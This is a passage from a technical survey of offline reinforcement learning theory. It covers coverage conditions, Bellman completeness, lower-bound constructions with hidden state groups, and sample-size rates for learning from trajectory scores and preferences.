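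From the third step on, the evaluated policy is always in $C$. This is not apparent from single transitions, because the first action usually leads from the merged group of $A$ and $B$ back to that group. With $H=20$ this happens at least 86% of the time, and in the grouped process the policy has at least a 2.7% probability of still being in the group at the last step. The data reach the group at that step only about once in a million episodes. The learner therefore cannot rule out that the policy's value depends on a reward it has almost never observed, even though the ordinary coverage coefficient grows only like $H^3$.

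A learner could detect the mistake from trajectories, since taking the first action twice in a row always leads to $C$. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues insert extra steps before each real transition. In an extra step, the first action leaves the state unchanged, while the second replaces it with a fresh draw from the data distribution for that stage. The data policy chooses between them with equal probability. After ten extra steps, the state is independent of everything earlier except in one case in 1,024, and more steps make the exceptions rarer. The learner then gets little more information from a trajectory than from separate transitions. The evaluated policy always takes the first action, so the extra steps do not change its value, and the coverage coefficient at most doubles. Estimating the value to within about $1/(240H)$ still takes exponentially many trajectories.

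The construction relies on $A$ and $B$ having the same value under the evaluated policy, which holds early in the episode because both soon lead to $C$. Under other policies, their values can differ. If a policy takes the first action once and the second from then on, it moves from $A$ to $B$ and may stay in the group until the end, whereas from $B$ it goes straight to $C$. Any reward at the end of the group then gives $A$ and $B$ different values. The positive results assume that every policy's $Q$-function is linear in known features, which would require the features to distinguish $A$ from $B$.

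Even that assumption does not imply Bellman completeness. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan illustrate this with a state where one action earns 1 immediately and the other earns 0.5 now and 0.5 at the next step. Both actions are worth 1, so they can have the same feature. If the learner currently estimates the next state's value as 0.3, the Bellman update gives 1 for the first action and 0.8 for the second, and no function of the shared feature can match both.

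The remedy is to skip states where the choice of action makes little difference under any policy. The learner follows the recorded trajectory through these states, adds up the rewards and uses an estimated value only at the next state where the choice matters. In this modified process the linear functions are complete, and skipping does little harm because the choice in the skipped states hardly matters. The method needs trajectories because separate transitions do not show the path through the skipped states. In the hidden-subset problem, it would skip every state after the start, so the estimate for action 2 would be the average final reward.

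The learner does not know in advance which states to skip, but about $Hd^2$ numbers, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to describe an adequate rule for skipping them. The algorithm searches over all such rules, keeps those whose estimates are consistent with the data, and picks the estimate with the highest value at the start. This optimism is safe under all-policy coverage because every remaining estimate is accurate for the policies that matter. Picking the highest value does not work for evaluation, so the 2025 algorithm instead searches for a rule under which replacing the evaluated policy's actions with the data policy's actions changes the estimated value as little as possible. This comparison requires knowing the data policy.

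Neither paper gives a computationally efficient version, and the sample sizes are large. If the data for the hidden-subset problem came from a policy that chose actions at random, then $C=4$, $H=3$ and $d=2$. The improved bound would be about $1{,}100{,}000/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, although averaging the rewards from a few hundred episodes would be enough.

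It is less clear how much trajectories help with general function classes. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan list the theorem of Foster and colleagues as a negative result for trajectories when a general class contains every policy's $Q$-function, but that theorem concerns separate transitions. Any class of $N$ functions is contained in the linear class that uses those functions as features, so the positive result gives a sample size polynomial in $N$, but sample efficiency would require a sample size polynomial in $\log N$.

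The negative result for policy evaluation does not automatically carry over to choosing a policy when only $Q^\star$ is in the function class, and Jia and colleagues leave that extension to future work. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound for choosing a policy from trajectories, but their data cover only the optimal policy.

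## Why covering the best policy alone can be insufficient

A pessimistic tabular learner needs data only on the state-action pairs that the comparison policy visits. For general function classes, researchers have found two ways to get a similar guarantee, and both need assumptions beyond the class containing $Q^\star$.

### Two guarantees from data on one policy

*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) applies pessimism to whole policies. The learner scores each candidate policy by the lowest return consistent with the data, then picks the policy with the highest score. This requires value estimates for every candidate, so the class of value functions must contain the Bellman update of each of its members under each candidate policy. This update uses the candidate policy's next action instead of the best one.

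*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* avoids scoring policies one by one. Its algorithm, PRO-RL, looks directly for the occupancy measure $d$ of a good policy. With a quadratic penalty, the problem is to maximize

$$\mathbb E_{d}[r]-\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\Big(\frac{d(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\Big)^2\Big]$$

over all $d$ that some policy could produce. The expectation in the penalty equals the average ratio of occupancy to data along the policy's own path, so the penalty is infinite for a policy that leaves the data. PRO-RL searches one class for the ratio $d/\mu$ and another for a value function that keeps $d$ consistent with the transitions. If the two classes contain the solutions of the penalized problem and the data cover its best policy, a polynomial number of records is enough.

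A small example shows why the penalty matters. In state $A$, action $L$ leads to $B$, which gives a reward of 1, and action $R$ leads to $C$. One of the two actions in $C$ also gives a reward of 1, but neither action appears in the data. All three states have an optimal value of 1, so $L$ and $R$ are equally good under $Q^\star$. Without the penalty, the algorithm may choose $R$ even with infinite data, and it then has no data for choosing an action in $C$. The penalty is infinite for any policy that visits $C$, so adding it makes $L$ the only solution. The guarantee for the unpenalized version needs extra conditions, including data on every state that any policy can reach.

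Q-learning-type algorithms approximate only $Q^\star$. One widely used example, Conservative Q-Learning, lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the data. A natural assumption for such methods is Bellman completeness, which makes learning possible when the data cover every policy. Liu and colleagues proved in 2026 that completeness is not enough when the data cover only the best policy.

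### Two untested actions and two hidden groups

The example with states $A$, $B$ and $C$ makes only one algorithm fail. An algorithm that checked its data would choose $L$, because $R$ leads to a state with no data. To make every algorithm fail, Liu and colleagues hide which first action leads to the state with the missing data.

The process has three steps. The learner first chooses between actions $u$ and $v$. One leads to a random state in a group $W_A$ and the other to a random state in a group $W_B$, and each group has $m$ states. These states offer only one action, which gives no reward and leads from $W_A$ to the state $s_A$ and from $W_B$ to the state $s_B$. In $s_A$ or $s_B$, the learner chooses among $x$, $y$ and $z$, and the episode ends.

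| Last action | Reward in $s_A$ | Reward in $s_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0 | 1 |
| The safe one of $x$ and $y$ | 1 | 0 |
| The harmful one of $x$ and $y$ | −2 | −2 |

The possible worlds differ in whether $u$ or $v$ leads to $W_B$, in whether $x$ or $y$ is harmful, and in which middle states belong to which group. The first action also earns a reward of 1 with probability $1/2$ if it leads to $W_A$ and $1/2+\Delta$ if it leads to $W_B$, where $\Delta$ is at most $1/4$.

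The best policy goes to $s_B$, takes $z$, and earns $3/2+\Delta$. A learner that could identify which of $x$ and $y$ is safe could instead go to $s_A$ and earn $3/2$. The $Q^\star$ values of the two first actions therefore differ by only $\Delta$.

The data contain $n$ records from each step. The first-step records contain $u$ and $v$ equally often, and the second-step records begin in a uniformly random middle state. The last-step records are split evenly between $s_A$ and $s_B$ but contain only $z$. The best policy therefore has a coverage coefficient of 2.

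The optimal value is 1 in both $s_A$ and $s_B$, so $Q^\star$ is 1 in every middle state, regardless of its group. A class of four functions then contains $Q^\star$ for every world, because the functions only have to differ in which first action is worth $\Delta$ more and which of $x$ and $y$ is harmful. The class is also complete, because each function assigns $s_A$ and $s_B$ a best value of 1, so its update is 1 in every middle state. At the start, the update is the true average first reward plus 1, which is the value the functions for the true world assign there.

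In the hidden-subset problem of Foster and colleagues, updating the wrong function reveals the subset, so a complete class has to be enormous. Here no update reveals the groups. The data also contain no unreachable states, since either first action leads to recorded states.

### A gap of $\Delta$ that costs a constant

A learner that takes $z$ at the end earns 1 in $s_B$ and 0 in $s_A$, so it needs to know whether $u$ or $v$ leads to $W_B$. As in the hidden-subset problem, it could find this out from records that share a middle state, but the expected number of such matches is $n^2/(2m)$. With a trillion middle states and 10,000 records per step, that is 0.0001. The learner could also use the first rewards, but distinguishing a mean of $1/2$ from $1/2+\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ records.

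Otherwise the learner has to guess. A wrong guess leads to $s_A$, where $z$ pays nothing and a random choice between $x$ and $y$ pays $-1/2$ on average. Taking $z$, the learner loses $1+\Delta$ compared with the best policy. Liu and colleagues show that for $m\ge4n^2$ the regret of any algorithm, averaged over all the worlds, is at least

$$\frac{1+\Delta}{2}\Big(1-\frac{6n^2}{m}-4\sqrt n\,\Delta\Big).$$

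With the same numbers and $\Delta=0.0001$, the bound is about 0.48, while the best return is about 1.5. An online learner would need just one episode, because it could take $u$ and see whether it arrived in $s_A$ or $s_B$.

In a two-action problem, a learner that fails to detect a gap of 0.0001 loses at most 0.0001, so on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ records per action are enough for a regret of $\varepsilon$, however small the gap. The loss is thousands of times larger here because $Q^\star$ is the value of an action when the learner takes the best action at every later step. The learner can't do that in $s_A$, because the data never include the best action there. For a learner that takes only $z$, the difference between the two first actions is $1+\Delta$ instead of $\Delta$.

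To get a bound for any regret $\varepsilon\le1/4$, Liu and colleagues add a new starting state. With probability $4\varepsilon$ it leads to the hard problem, and otherwise to a chain of states without rewards. The learner now has to bring its regret within the hard problem down to 1/4, but only a share $4\varepsilon$ of the data is informative. The number of records it needs is at least on the order of

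$$\frac1\varepsilon\,\min\Big\{\sqrt S,\ \frac1{\Delta^2}\Big\}.$$

The constants are modest, so for $\varepsilon=1/4$ and $\Delta=0.001$ the proof requires only about 3,900 records per step, even with a trillion middle states. But $S$ can be arbitrarily large and $\Delta$ arbitrarily small, so no sample size that depends only on $\varepsilon$, the coverage coefficient, the horizon and the class size can be enough.

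**Whole trajectories.** In the three-step process, a single trajectory would show whether $u$ leads to $s_A$ or $s_B$. Liu and colleagues therefore repeat the middle layer about $H$ times and, as in the extra steps of Jia and colleagues, let the data policy redraw the state from both groups with probability 1/2 in each added layer. A redraw costs 2, so the best policy always stays in its group, and its coverage coefficient is at most 4. With $H=24$, only about one trajectory in a million avoids a redraw. The learner needs at least on the order of

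$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\,\mathrm{poly}(H)}\min\Big\{2^H,\ \sqrt S,\ \frac1{\Delta^2}\Big\}$$

trajectories, where $\mathrm{poly}(H)$ is a polynomial in the horizon.

### Why the earlier guarantees do not apply

All-policy coverage would make this family easy. The data would include both $x$ and $y$ in $s_A$, so a learner could identify the harmful one from a few records. It could then take either first action and lose at most $\Delta$.

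The method of Xie, Cheng and colleagues needs a function class that contains the value function of every candidate policy. The policy that always takes $z$ has value 0 on $W_A$ and 1 on $W_B$, so the class would need a separate function for each way of dividing the middle states. The sample size in the guarantee would then grow in proportion to $m$. A class of density ratios has the same problem, because the best policy's ratio is 0 on $W_A$ and 2 on $W_B$.

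*The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) shows that for linear classes, realizable $Q^\star$, Bellman completeness and coverage of the best policy are together sufficient. This is compatible with the previous result, although the two look contradictory, because completeness is much more demanding for a linear class than for four separate functions.

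A linear class that contains two functions also contains their average. The average of a function in which $x$ is harmful and one in which $y$ is harmful assigns $-1/2$ to $x$ and $y$ and 0 to $z$ in $s_A$, so the best value there is 0. In $s_B$ it assigns $-1$ to $x$ and $y$ and 1 to $z$, so the best value is 1. Its Bellman update is therefore 0 on $W_A$ and 1 on $W_B$, which distinguishes the two sets, while the original four functions do not. For the linear class to be complete in every possible world, it would need a separate feature for each middle state. The guarantee for linear classes would still hold, but the number of features would grow with the number of states.

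### Knowing the values and choosing a policy

In the hard family, the learner knows $Q^\star$ almost exactly wherever it has data. It knows the values in the middle states and the value of $z$, and it knows the values at the start to within $\Delta$. Liu and colleagues conclude that offline learning has two separate difficulties: estimating the values and choosing a policy that does well under all the value functions still possible.

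They illustrate the choice with one state, two actions and two possible value functions. The table uses a gap parameter of 0.01.

| True function | Value of $x$ | Value of $y$ | Regret of choosing $x$ | Regret of choosing $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_x$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $f_y$ | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0 |

A learner that is pessimistic about policies compares the worst value of each action, which is 0.49 for $x$ and 0 for $y$, and chooses $x$. A learner that is pessimistic about value functions selects the function with the lowest optimal value, which is $f_y$ with 0.51, and takes the best action under it, $y$. The second learner avoids a possible loss of 0.02 but risks a loss of 1.

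Earlier methods based on $Q^\star$, including the one in *Offline Reinforcement Learning under Value and Density-ratio Realizability* (Chen and Jiang, 2022), used pessimism about value functions. They did so because, in problems with several steps, a candidate for $Q^\star$ gives the return of the best policy in a world but generally not that of any other policy, so the learner cannot determine a policy's worst-case return from the candidates.

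Liu and colleagues get around this by considering every world $M$ whose optimal $Q$-function is among the candidates that the data leave open. They treat the decision as a game. The learner picks a distribution $\rho$ over policies and an opponent picks a world, and the opponent pays a penalty if the world disagrees with the remaining candidates. The value of the game is the decision complexity,

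$$\min_\rho\max_M\ \mathbb E_{\pi\sim\rho}\Big[J_M(\pi_M)-J_M(\pi)-\lambda\max_f D^{\pi_M}(f,M)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_M$ is the best policy in $M$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. In the conditions discussed below, $D^{\pi}(f,M)$ is the square of the total Bellman error of $f$ in $M$, averaged over the path of $\pi$. The true world $M^\star$ is one of the opponent's options, so the learner's regret is at most the decision complexity plus $\lambda$ times the estimation error $\max_f D^{\pi^\star}(f,M^\star)$.

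Similar measures for online learning compute the error along the path of the learner's own policy, where the learner can collect new data. An offline learner can't collect new data. When the error is computed along the path of $\pi_M$ instead, a world whose best policy the data cover poorly can incur a large penalty, so the learner has less need to guard against that world.

In the hard family, a candidate that assigns the extra $\Delta$ to the wrong first action has an estimation error of $\Delta^2$, which is $10^{-8}$ for $\Delta=0.0001$. The decision complexity is at least $(1+\Delta)/2-\lambda\Delta^2$, so it stays close to 1/2 unless $\lambda$ is of order $1/\Delta^2$. But a $\lambda$ that large would make the estimation term comparable to 1/2. The two terms always sum to at least $(1+\Delta)/2$, the regret of a random guess.

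### Conditions that restore learning

Decision complexity is small if any policy that is best in some remaining world must either resemble $\pi^\star$ or cause a noticeable Bellman error. Liu and colleagues give three conditions that ensure this.

Suppose there is a value gap of $\Delta$, meaning that in every state the best action is better than the next by at least $\Delta$ under $Q^\star$. If the best policy of another world disagrees with $\pi^\star$ in some states, each disagreement lowers the return by up to $H$ but adds at least $\Delta$ to the Bellman errors. The regret from the remaining uncertainty is therefore at most about $H/\Delta$ times the square root of the estimation error. Chen and Jiang gave a guarantee of this type in 2022, but it depended on the true gap only if the learner knew the gap or collected new data online.

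**Curved action sets.** With continuous actions there is usually no gap, because actions very close to the best one are almost as good. In a linear setting, a curvature condition can replace the gap. It requires an action whose features lie at distance $\delta$ from those of the best action to be worse by at least $\kappa\delta^\beta$. This holds with $\beta=2$ if the possible features form a ball. The values of two actions whose features are $\delta$ apart must also differ by at most $L\delta$ under every policy. The hard family does not satisfy both conditions when $\Delta$ is tiny, because $u$ and $v$ have nearly equal optimal values but very different values under a policy that takes $z$.

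**Regularized objectives.** In a regularized Markov decision process, the learner pays a cost at each step for departing from a reference policy. The usual cost is $\alpha$ times the relative entropy between the two policies' action probabilities, which is also a common penalty in language-model training. The best action probabilities are then

$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^\star(s,a)/\alpha},$$

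where $Q^\star$ now includes the later costs. A small error in $Q^\star$ changes these probabilities only slightly, whereas without the cost it can switch the policy from one action to another. The objective is also curved around its maximum, so a deviation of size $\eta$ from the best probabilities costs on the order of $\eta^2$.

Each row of the table assumes Bellman completeness in addition to the listed condition. Under Bellman completeness, the estimation error $D$ is of order $H^3C/n$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient of the best policy for the relevant objective. The table omits constants and logarithms, and its first two rows assume that the learner has chosen $\lambda$ optimally.

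| Condition | Regret | Records that suffice for regret $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Value gap $\Delta$ | $H\sqrt D/\Delta$ | $H^5C/(\Delta^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Curvature $\kappa$, $\beta$ | $L(\sqrt D/\kappa)^{1/\beta}$ | $H^3CL^{2\beta}/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^{2\beta})$ |
| Relative-entropy cost $\alpha$ | $(1+H/\alpha)(1+H^3/\alpha)\sqrt D$ | $H^3C(1+H/\alpha)^2(1+H^3/\alpha)^2/\varepsilon^2$ |

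The best $\lambda$ depends on the gap and the coverage coefficient, which the learner may not know. Setting $\lambda=\sqrt n$ requires neither and gives regret of order $(H^2/\Delta^2+H^3C)/\sqrt n$. The required number of records then grows like $1/\Delta^4$ for small gaps, while the lower bound grows only like $1/\Delta^2$. For a ball of actions, the rate in the table is $1/\varepsilon^4$.

The rate for regularized objectives understates how much data is needed when $\alpha$ is small. With ten steps and $\alpha=1$, the explicit factor in front of $\sqrt D$ is about 123,000, and when $\alpha$ is small, halving it multiplies the required number of records by about 16. Regret here also includes the cost of departing from the reference policy, so a learner meant to maximize only the original reward has to keep $\alpha$ small. *Offline Minimax Soft-Q-learning under Realizability and Partial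 Coverage* (Uehara, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) had earlier obtained a rate of $1/\varepsilon^4$. According to Liu and colleagues, that analysis bounds the performance gap under the unregularized reward, so the two rates may not be directly comparable.

Regularization also changes what the assumptions require. If the reference policy in the hard family sometimes takes $x$ and $y$, the regularized best policy does too, so data that cover the regularized best policy must include both actions. If the reference policy never takes them, $s_A$ is worth 0 and $s_B$ is worth 1, so a class that contains the regularized $Q^\star$ must distinguish $W_A$ from $W_B$. In both cases, the assumptions exclude the original problem.

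Each of the three conditions also works with other ways of keeping the estimation error small. One is a class that contains the density ratio of the best policy, an assumption made by Chen and Jiang and by Uehara and colleagues. Another is low Bellman rank, which means that the average Bellman error of any function under any policy is the inner product of two low-dimensional vectors, one for the function and one for the policy. The data must then contain pairs of independent records from the same policy. Multiplying the two errors in a pair gives an unbiased estimate of the squared average error, without the variance term that biases estimates from single records. But the estimation error shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$, so even with a value gap the learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ records.

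Conservative Q-Learning fits the setting that combines completeness with a regularized objective. Liu and colleagues give a sample-size guarantee for it, which they describe as the first beyond the tabular case.

### When the covered policy is not the best one

In a tabular problem, the pessimistic rule competes with every policy that the data cover, even if none of them is optimal. This matters because historical data often cover a reasonable policy but not the best one. A function class that contains $Q^\star$ does not provide the same guarantee.

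*On the Role of General Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proved that covering the best policy alone can be insufficient, two years before the theorem of Liu and colleagues. In its example, one of two first actions leads to a rewarding state $X$ with probability 7/8 and otherwise to a state $Y$. The other always leads to $Y$. From $Y$ the learner can move to a state $Z$, where one of two actions gives a reward at every step. A learner who knew which action that was would do as well from $Y$ as from $X$, so both first actions have the same value under $Q^\star$. But the data contain no records from $Z$, and hidden groups of middle states conceal which first action usually leads to $X$.

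The data cover the policy that heads for $X$ and never enters $Z$, with a coefficient of at most 32, and a class of eight functions contains both $Q^\star$ and this policy's $Q$-function. Even so, for any sample size there is a family of this kind on which every algorithm, in some world, earns at least $\gamma^2/16$ less than the covered policy, which earns $7\gamma^2/8$ there. In the construction of Liu and colleagues, the small bonus $\Delta$ makes the covered policy optimal, which removes this limitation.

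A value gap does not help a learner compete with a covered but suboptimal policy. Liu and colleagues change their example so that the first reward for $u$ is 0.1 higher, whichever group $u$ leads to. The learner can detect this difference from a modest number of records, but the difference no longer indicates how to reach $s_B$. The learner still has constant regret relative to the policy that goes to $s_B$ and takes $z$.

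Mao and colleagues also show how learning can fail when the data cover every policy but the class describes only one optimal policy. Each first action has its own group of middle states. The better action leads to states that go to a rewarding state half the time and to an unrewarding state otherwise. The other action leads only to states that always go to the unrewarding state, but the data mix these with unreachable states that always go to a rewarding one. This mixture, another case of over-coverage, makes the two groups look alike in separate records.

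$Q^\star$ would distinguish the unreachable states from the rest of their group, so the class instead contains the $Q$-function of a policy that is optimal from the start but would take the wrong action in the rewarding state on the inferior side. The policy never reaches that state, so the mistake does not reduce its return. Under this policy, every state in the inferior group has value zero, so the value function does not reveal which states are unreachable.

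The coverage coefficient is at most 16 for every policy, and the data also satisfy a version of pushforward coverage. The learner may also search a class of four density ratios that contains the correct one. The learner's worst-case regret is still at least $\gamma^2/8$, a quarter of the best return, at any sample size. This result does not apply to PRO-RL because PRO-RL's value class must contain the solution of the penalized problem, which would distinguish the unreachable states. Mao and colleagues point out that they had to leave $Q^\star$ out of their value class because Xie and Jiang had already shown that $Q^\star$ and pushforward coverage together are sufficient.

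## When rewards must be inferred from comparisons or final outcomes

The lower bounds so far assume that each record includes the reward for that step, but many datasets lack these rewards. A hospital may record only whether a patient recovered, and a person who compares two answers from a language model usually judges each answer as a whole. The learner then has either one score per trajectory, whose average is the total reward $r(\tau)=\sum_h r_h(s_h,a_h)$, or a preference between two trajectories. The Bradley–Terry model applies here with total rewards in place of the rewards of single answers, so a person prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r(\tau)-r(\tau'))})$.

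A reward function fitted to such data may predict totals well for the recorded trajectories, but the learner needs the totals of a new policy's trajectories. The most direct way to relate the two is the trajectory coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\mathrm{traj}}=\max_\tau\frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{d^\mu(\tau)},$$

where $d^\pi(\tau)$ and $d^\mu(\tau)$ are the probabilities of the whole trajectory under the policy and in the data. The ordinary coverage coefficient, taken separately at each step, will be called the step coefficient $C$ here.

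In the earlier process with one state and two actions, here called $a$ and $b$, the data policy flips a fair coin to choose an action at each of $H=20$ steps. The policy that always takes $a$ has a step coefficient of 2 but a trajectory coefficient of about a million. The number of samples needed can scale with either coefficient, depending on how the step rewards combine and how the data policy chose its actions.

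### A guarantee based on whole trajectories

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the total reward be any function of the trajectory with values between 0 and $r_{\max}$, not necessarily a sum over steps. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function in its class that fits the recorded preferences almost as well as the best one. Preferences determine only differences in reward between trajectories, so FREEHAND must compare each policy with a reference distribution. It scores a policy by how far its return exceeds the reference's in the worst case over the reward functions it kept, and picks the policy with the highest score.

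Suppose the class contains the true reward and the learner knows the transition probabilities. With $N$ comparisons, the regret relative to any target policy is then, with probability $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

$$\kappa\,C_r\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $\mathcal N$ is the number of functions needed to approximate the class closely, and $C_r$ is the largest factor by which an error in reward differences can grow between the data and the target policy. If the reference is the data distribution, $C_r$ is at most $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{traj}}}$, and the learned policy also does at least as well as the data. For a restricted class, such as linear rewards, $C_r$ can be much smaller. Unknown transition probabilities add a second term, which depends only on single-step coverage.

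The factor $\kappa$ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the preference curve, about $e^{r_{\max}}$ in the Bradley–Terry model. A person prefers a trajectory that is 10 points better with probability 0.99995 and one that is 11 points better with probability 0.99998, so it is very hard to tell the two gaps apart from the person's choices. The number of comparisons grows with $\kappa^2$, which is about 26 for $r_{\max}=1$ and about 485 million for $r_{\max}=10$. Zhan and colleagues point out that if total rewards grow with the number of steps, the number of comparisons becomes exponential in the horizon, regardless of coverage.

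Some dependence on trajectory coverage is unavoidable in this setting. For any $C\ge2$ and large enough $N$, every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{C/N}$ on some problem whose trajectory coefficient is at most $C$. The proof uses data with only two trajectories, one that always takes $a$ and one that always takes $b$, and treats each as a single action in the two-world argument.

A second lower bound shows that a small step coefficient can be useless even when the total reward is the sum of the step rewards. The problem has two steps and one state. Action $a$ earns 1 at each step in World A and 0 in World B, and the reverse holds for action $b$.

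| Actions | Share of the data | Total in World A | Total in World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $a$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $a$, then $b$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$, then $a$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$, then $b$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each action makes up half the data at each step, so the best policy has a step coefficient of 2 in both worlds. But every recorded trajectory has a total reward of 1, so every preference is equally likely to go either way, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the worlds. Scores for whole trajectories would not help either, but the reward from a single step would identify the world. Any policy's returns in the two worlds add up to 2, and so do its regrets. Every algorithm therefore has a regret of at least 1, half the best return, in one of the worlds.

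Zhan and colleagues conclude that step coverage cannot replace trajectory coverage without further assumptions, and suggest assumptions about the structure of the reward as an example. Additive rewards are not enough by themselves, because the rewards in this problem are already sums over steps.

### Why coverage of single steps can be enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. Let $f$ be the error of a learned reward, with values between $-1$ and 1 at each step, and let $f(\tau)$ be its sum along a trajectory. Their change-of-measure lemma states that, up to logarithmic factors,

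$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[f(\tau)^2\big]\ \lesssim\ H^3\,C\;\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[f(\tau)^2\big].$$

A small error on recorded totals therefore implies a small error on the new policy's totals. The second error can exceed the first by a factor that grows with the step coefficient rather than the trajectory coefficient.

The lemma requires that the data come from a Markov policy, which chooses each action based only on the current state. The two-step data violate this condition because the state stays the same but the second action is always the opposite of the first. A Markov policy with the same step frequencies would also produce "$a$, then $a$" and "$b$, then $b$", each in a quarter of the trajectories. People would prefer the better of these two with probability 0.88, and a few dozen such comparisons would identify the world.

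Including the previous action in the state would make the original data policy Markov, but the best policy would then visit a state-action pair that the data never contain, so its step coefficient would be infinite. The condition can also fail when data from ordinary Markov policies are pooled. If one clinic treats only at the first visit and another only at the second, each follows a Markov policy when the state includes the visit number, but their pooled records have the same form as the table.

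The 20-step example shows why independent choices help. Let $e_h(a)$ and $e_h(b)$ be the errors of the learned reward at step $h$, let $\delta_h$ be half their difference, and let $m$ be the average error of the total in the data. Because the data policy flips a separate coin at each step, the average squared error of the total is

$$m^2+\sum_{h=1}^{20}\delta_h^2 .$$

The errors at two steps cannot cancel in every trajectory. For the policy that always takes $a$, the error is $m+\sum_h\delta_h$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its square is at most 21 times the expression above. If the reward did not have to be a sum, the entire error could occur only on the trajectory that always takes $a$, and the factor would be $2^{20}$.

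With many states, the proof applies the same idea at each state. Under a Markov data policy, the steps before and after the state at step $h$ are independent given that state, so a positive error before it cannot reliably offset a negative one after it. If the total error is small, the error before the state and the error after it must therefore each be nearly constant given that state, except in states that the data rarely visit. The new policy visits those states at most $C$ times as often as the data policy does.

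The lemma gives a simple way to use trajectory scores. The learner fits step rewards to the totals in half of the data by least squares, labels the steps in the other half with the fitted rewards, and runs any offline algorithm on the result. For returns between 0 and 1, Jia and colleagues show that this adds regret of at most order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the class of reward functions. Here $C$ must bound the step coefficient of every policy the algorithm might output, because the algorithm treats the fitted reward as correct and may choose a policy that exploits its errors. A pessimistic version, which considers a separate reward function for each candidate policy, needs coverage only of the best one.

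The analysis also covers preferences, but the error grows by an additional factor of order $V_{\max}e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest total reward. Jia and colleagues attribute the exponential to the Bradley–Terry model rather than to their proof. Additive rewards and Markov data thus remove the exponential factor due to trajectory coverage, but not the one due to comparing trajectories whose total rewards are far apart.

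### The price of one score per trajectory

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determine how the cost depends on the horizon for additive rewards and Markov data. Their algorithm, OPAC, searches jointly for a reward function and a value function. The reward must fit the trajectory scores, and the value function must nearly satisfy the Bellman equation for that reward. Among the pairs that do both, OPAC favours those that make the current policy look worst relative to the data, and then it moves the policy towards actions with higher estimated values. After enough rounds, its regret is of order

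$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},$$

up to logarithms, for rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. Here $C$ is the step coefficient of the best policy only. On the same scale, this improves the rate of Jia and colleagues by a factor of $\sqrt H$.

The assumptions about function classes are strong. The reward class must contain the true reward, and the class of value functions must contain the Bellman update of each member under every candidate policy and every candidate reward. The lower bound of Liu and colleagues does not apply here, because their problems satisfy this second condition, called completeness, only for the update that takes the best next action.

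Ren and Xie also prove a matching lower bound. For long horizons and $n\ge64H^2$, every algorithm has regret of at least order $H^2/\sqrt n$ on some problem with a step coefficient of at most 2. Reducing the regret to $\varepsilon$ can therefore require on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. The hard problems are chains with one state per step, two actions and no random transitions, so neither exploration nor missing states can explain the regret.

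The 20-step example again shows where it comes from. Suppose each trajectory gets a random score of 0 or 20 whose mean is the trajectory's total reward. For totals near 10, the standard deviation of a score is about 10. To learn which action is better at a given step, the learner compares the average scores of trajectories that took $a$ there with those that took $b$. With 40,000 trajectories, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.1. If the two actions differ by 0.075 at every step, the learner picks the worse one about 23% of the time and loses about 0.34 in total.

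If the records instead showed each step's reward as 0 or 1, the standard error would be 0.005, and the loss would be about 0.017 even for the least favourable difference. Reducing the loss by a factor of 20 with trajectory scores would take 400 times as many trajectories, because the learner has to average out the randomness of the other nineteen steps to see the effect of each action. With exact scores, 21 suitable trajectories would be enough to work out every difference in this example.

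Ren and Xie estimate that using outcome scores instead of step rewards increases the number of trajectories needed by a factor of $H$, because they compare against the known lower bound with step rewards, which is of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. That bound comes from problems with uncertain transitions. On a chain like the one in the example, $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories with step rewards are enough, so the increase there is a factor of $H^2$.

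In the 20-step example, with a target regret of 5% of the maximum return, the rate for additive rewards gives about 320,000 trajectories and a rate based on the trajectory coefficient gives about 420 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. At 40 steps, the estimate for additive rewards grows fourfold, while the one based on the trajectory coefficient grows a millionfold.

OPAC also works with preferences, and its leading term still grows like $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$, with additional constants that describe the comparison model over total rewards from 0 to $H$. Ren and Xie treat the comparison model as fixed, so the dependence on the range of total rewards stays in those constants. The $H^2$ factor therefore captures the full dependence on the horizon only when longer trajectories do not make the choices more one-sided.

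### When every step must succeed

Many outcomes are not sums. A proof is correct only if all its steps are correct. If each step earns 0 or 1 and the outcome is their product, the trajectory succeeds only if every step does. Ren and Xie prove that for this objective, every offline learner has a regret of at least

$$\frac14\left(1-\frac{n}{2^{H-1}}\right)$$

on some problem, even with deterministic transitions, a step coefficient of at most 2 and a learner that knows how the steps combine. For $H=20$, a regret below 1/8 requires at least 262,144 trajectories.

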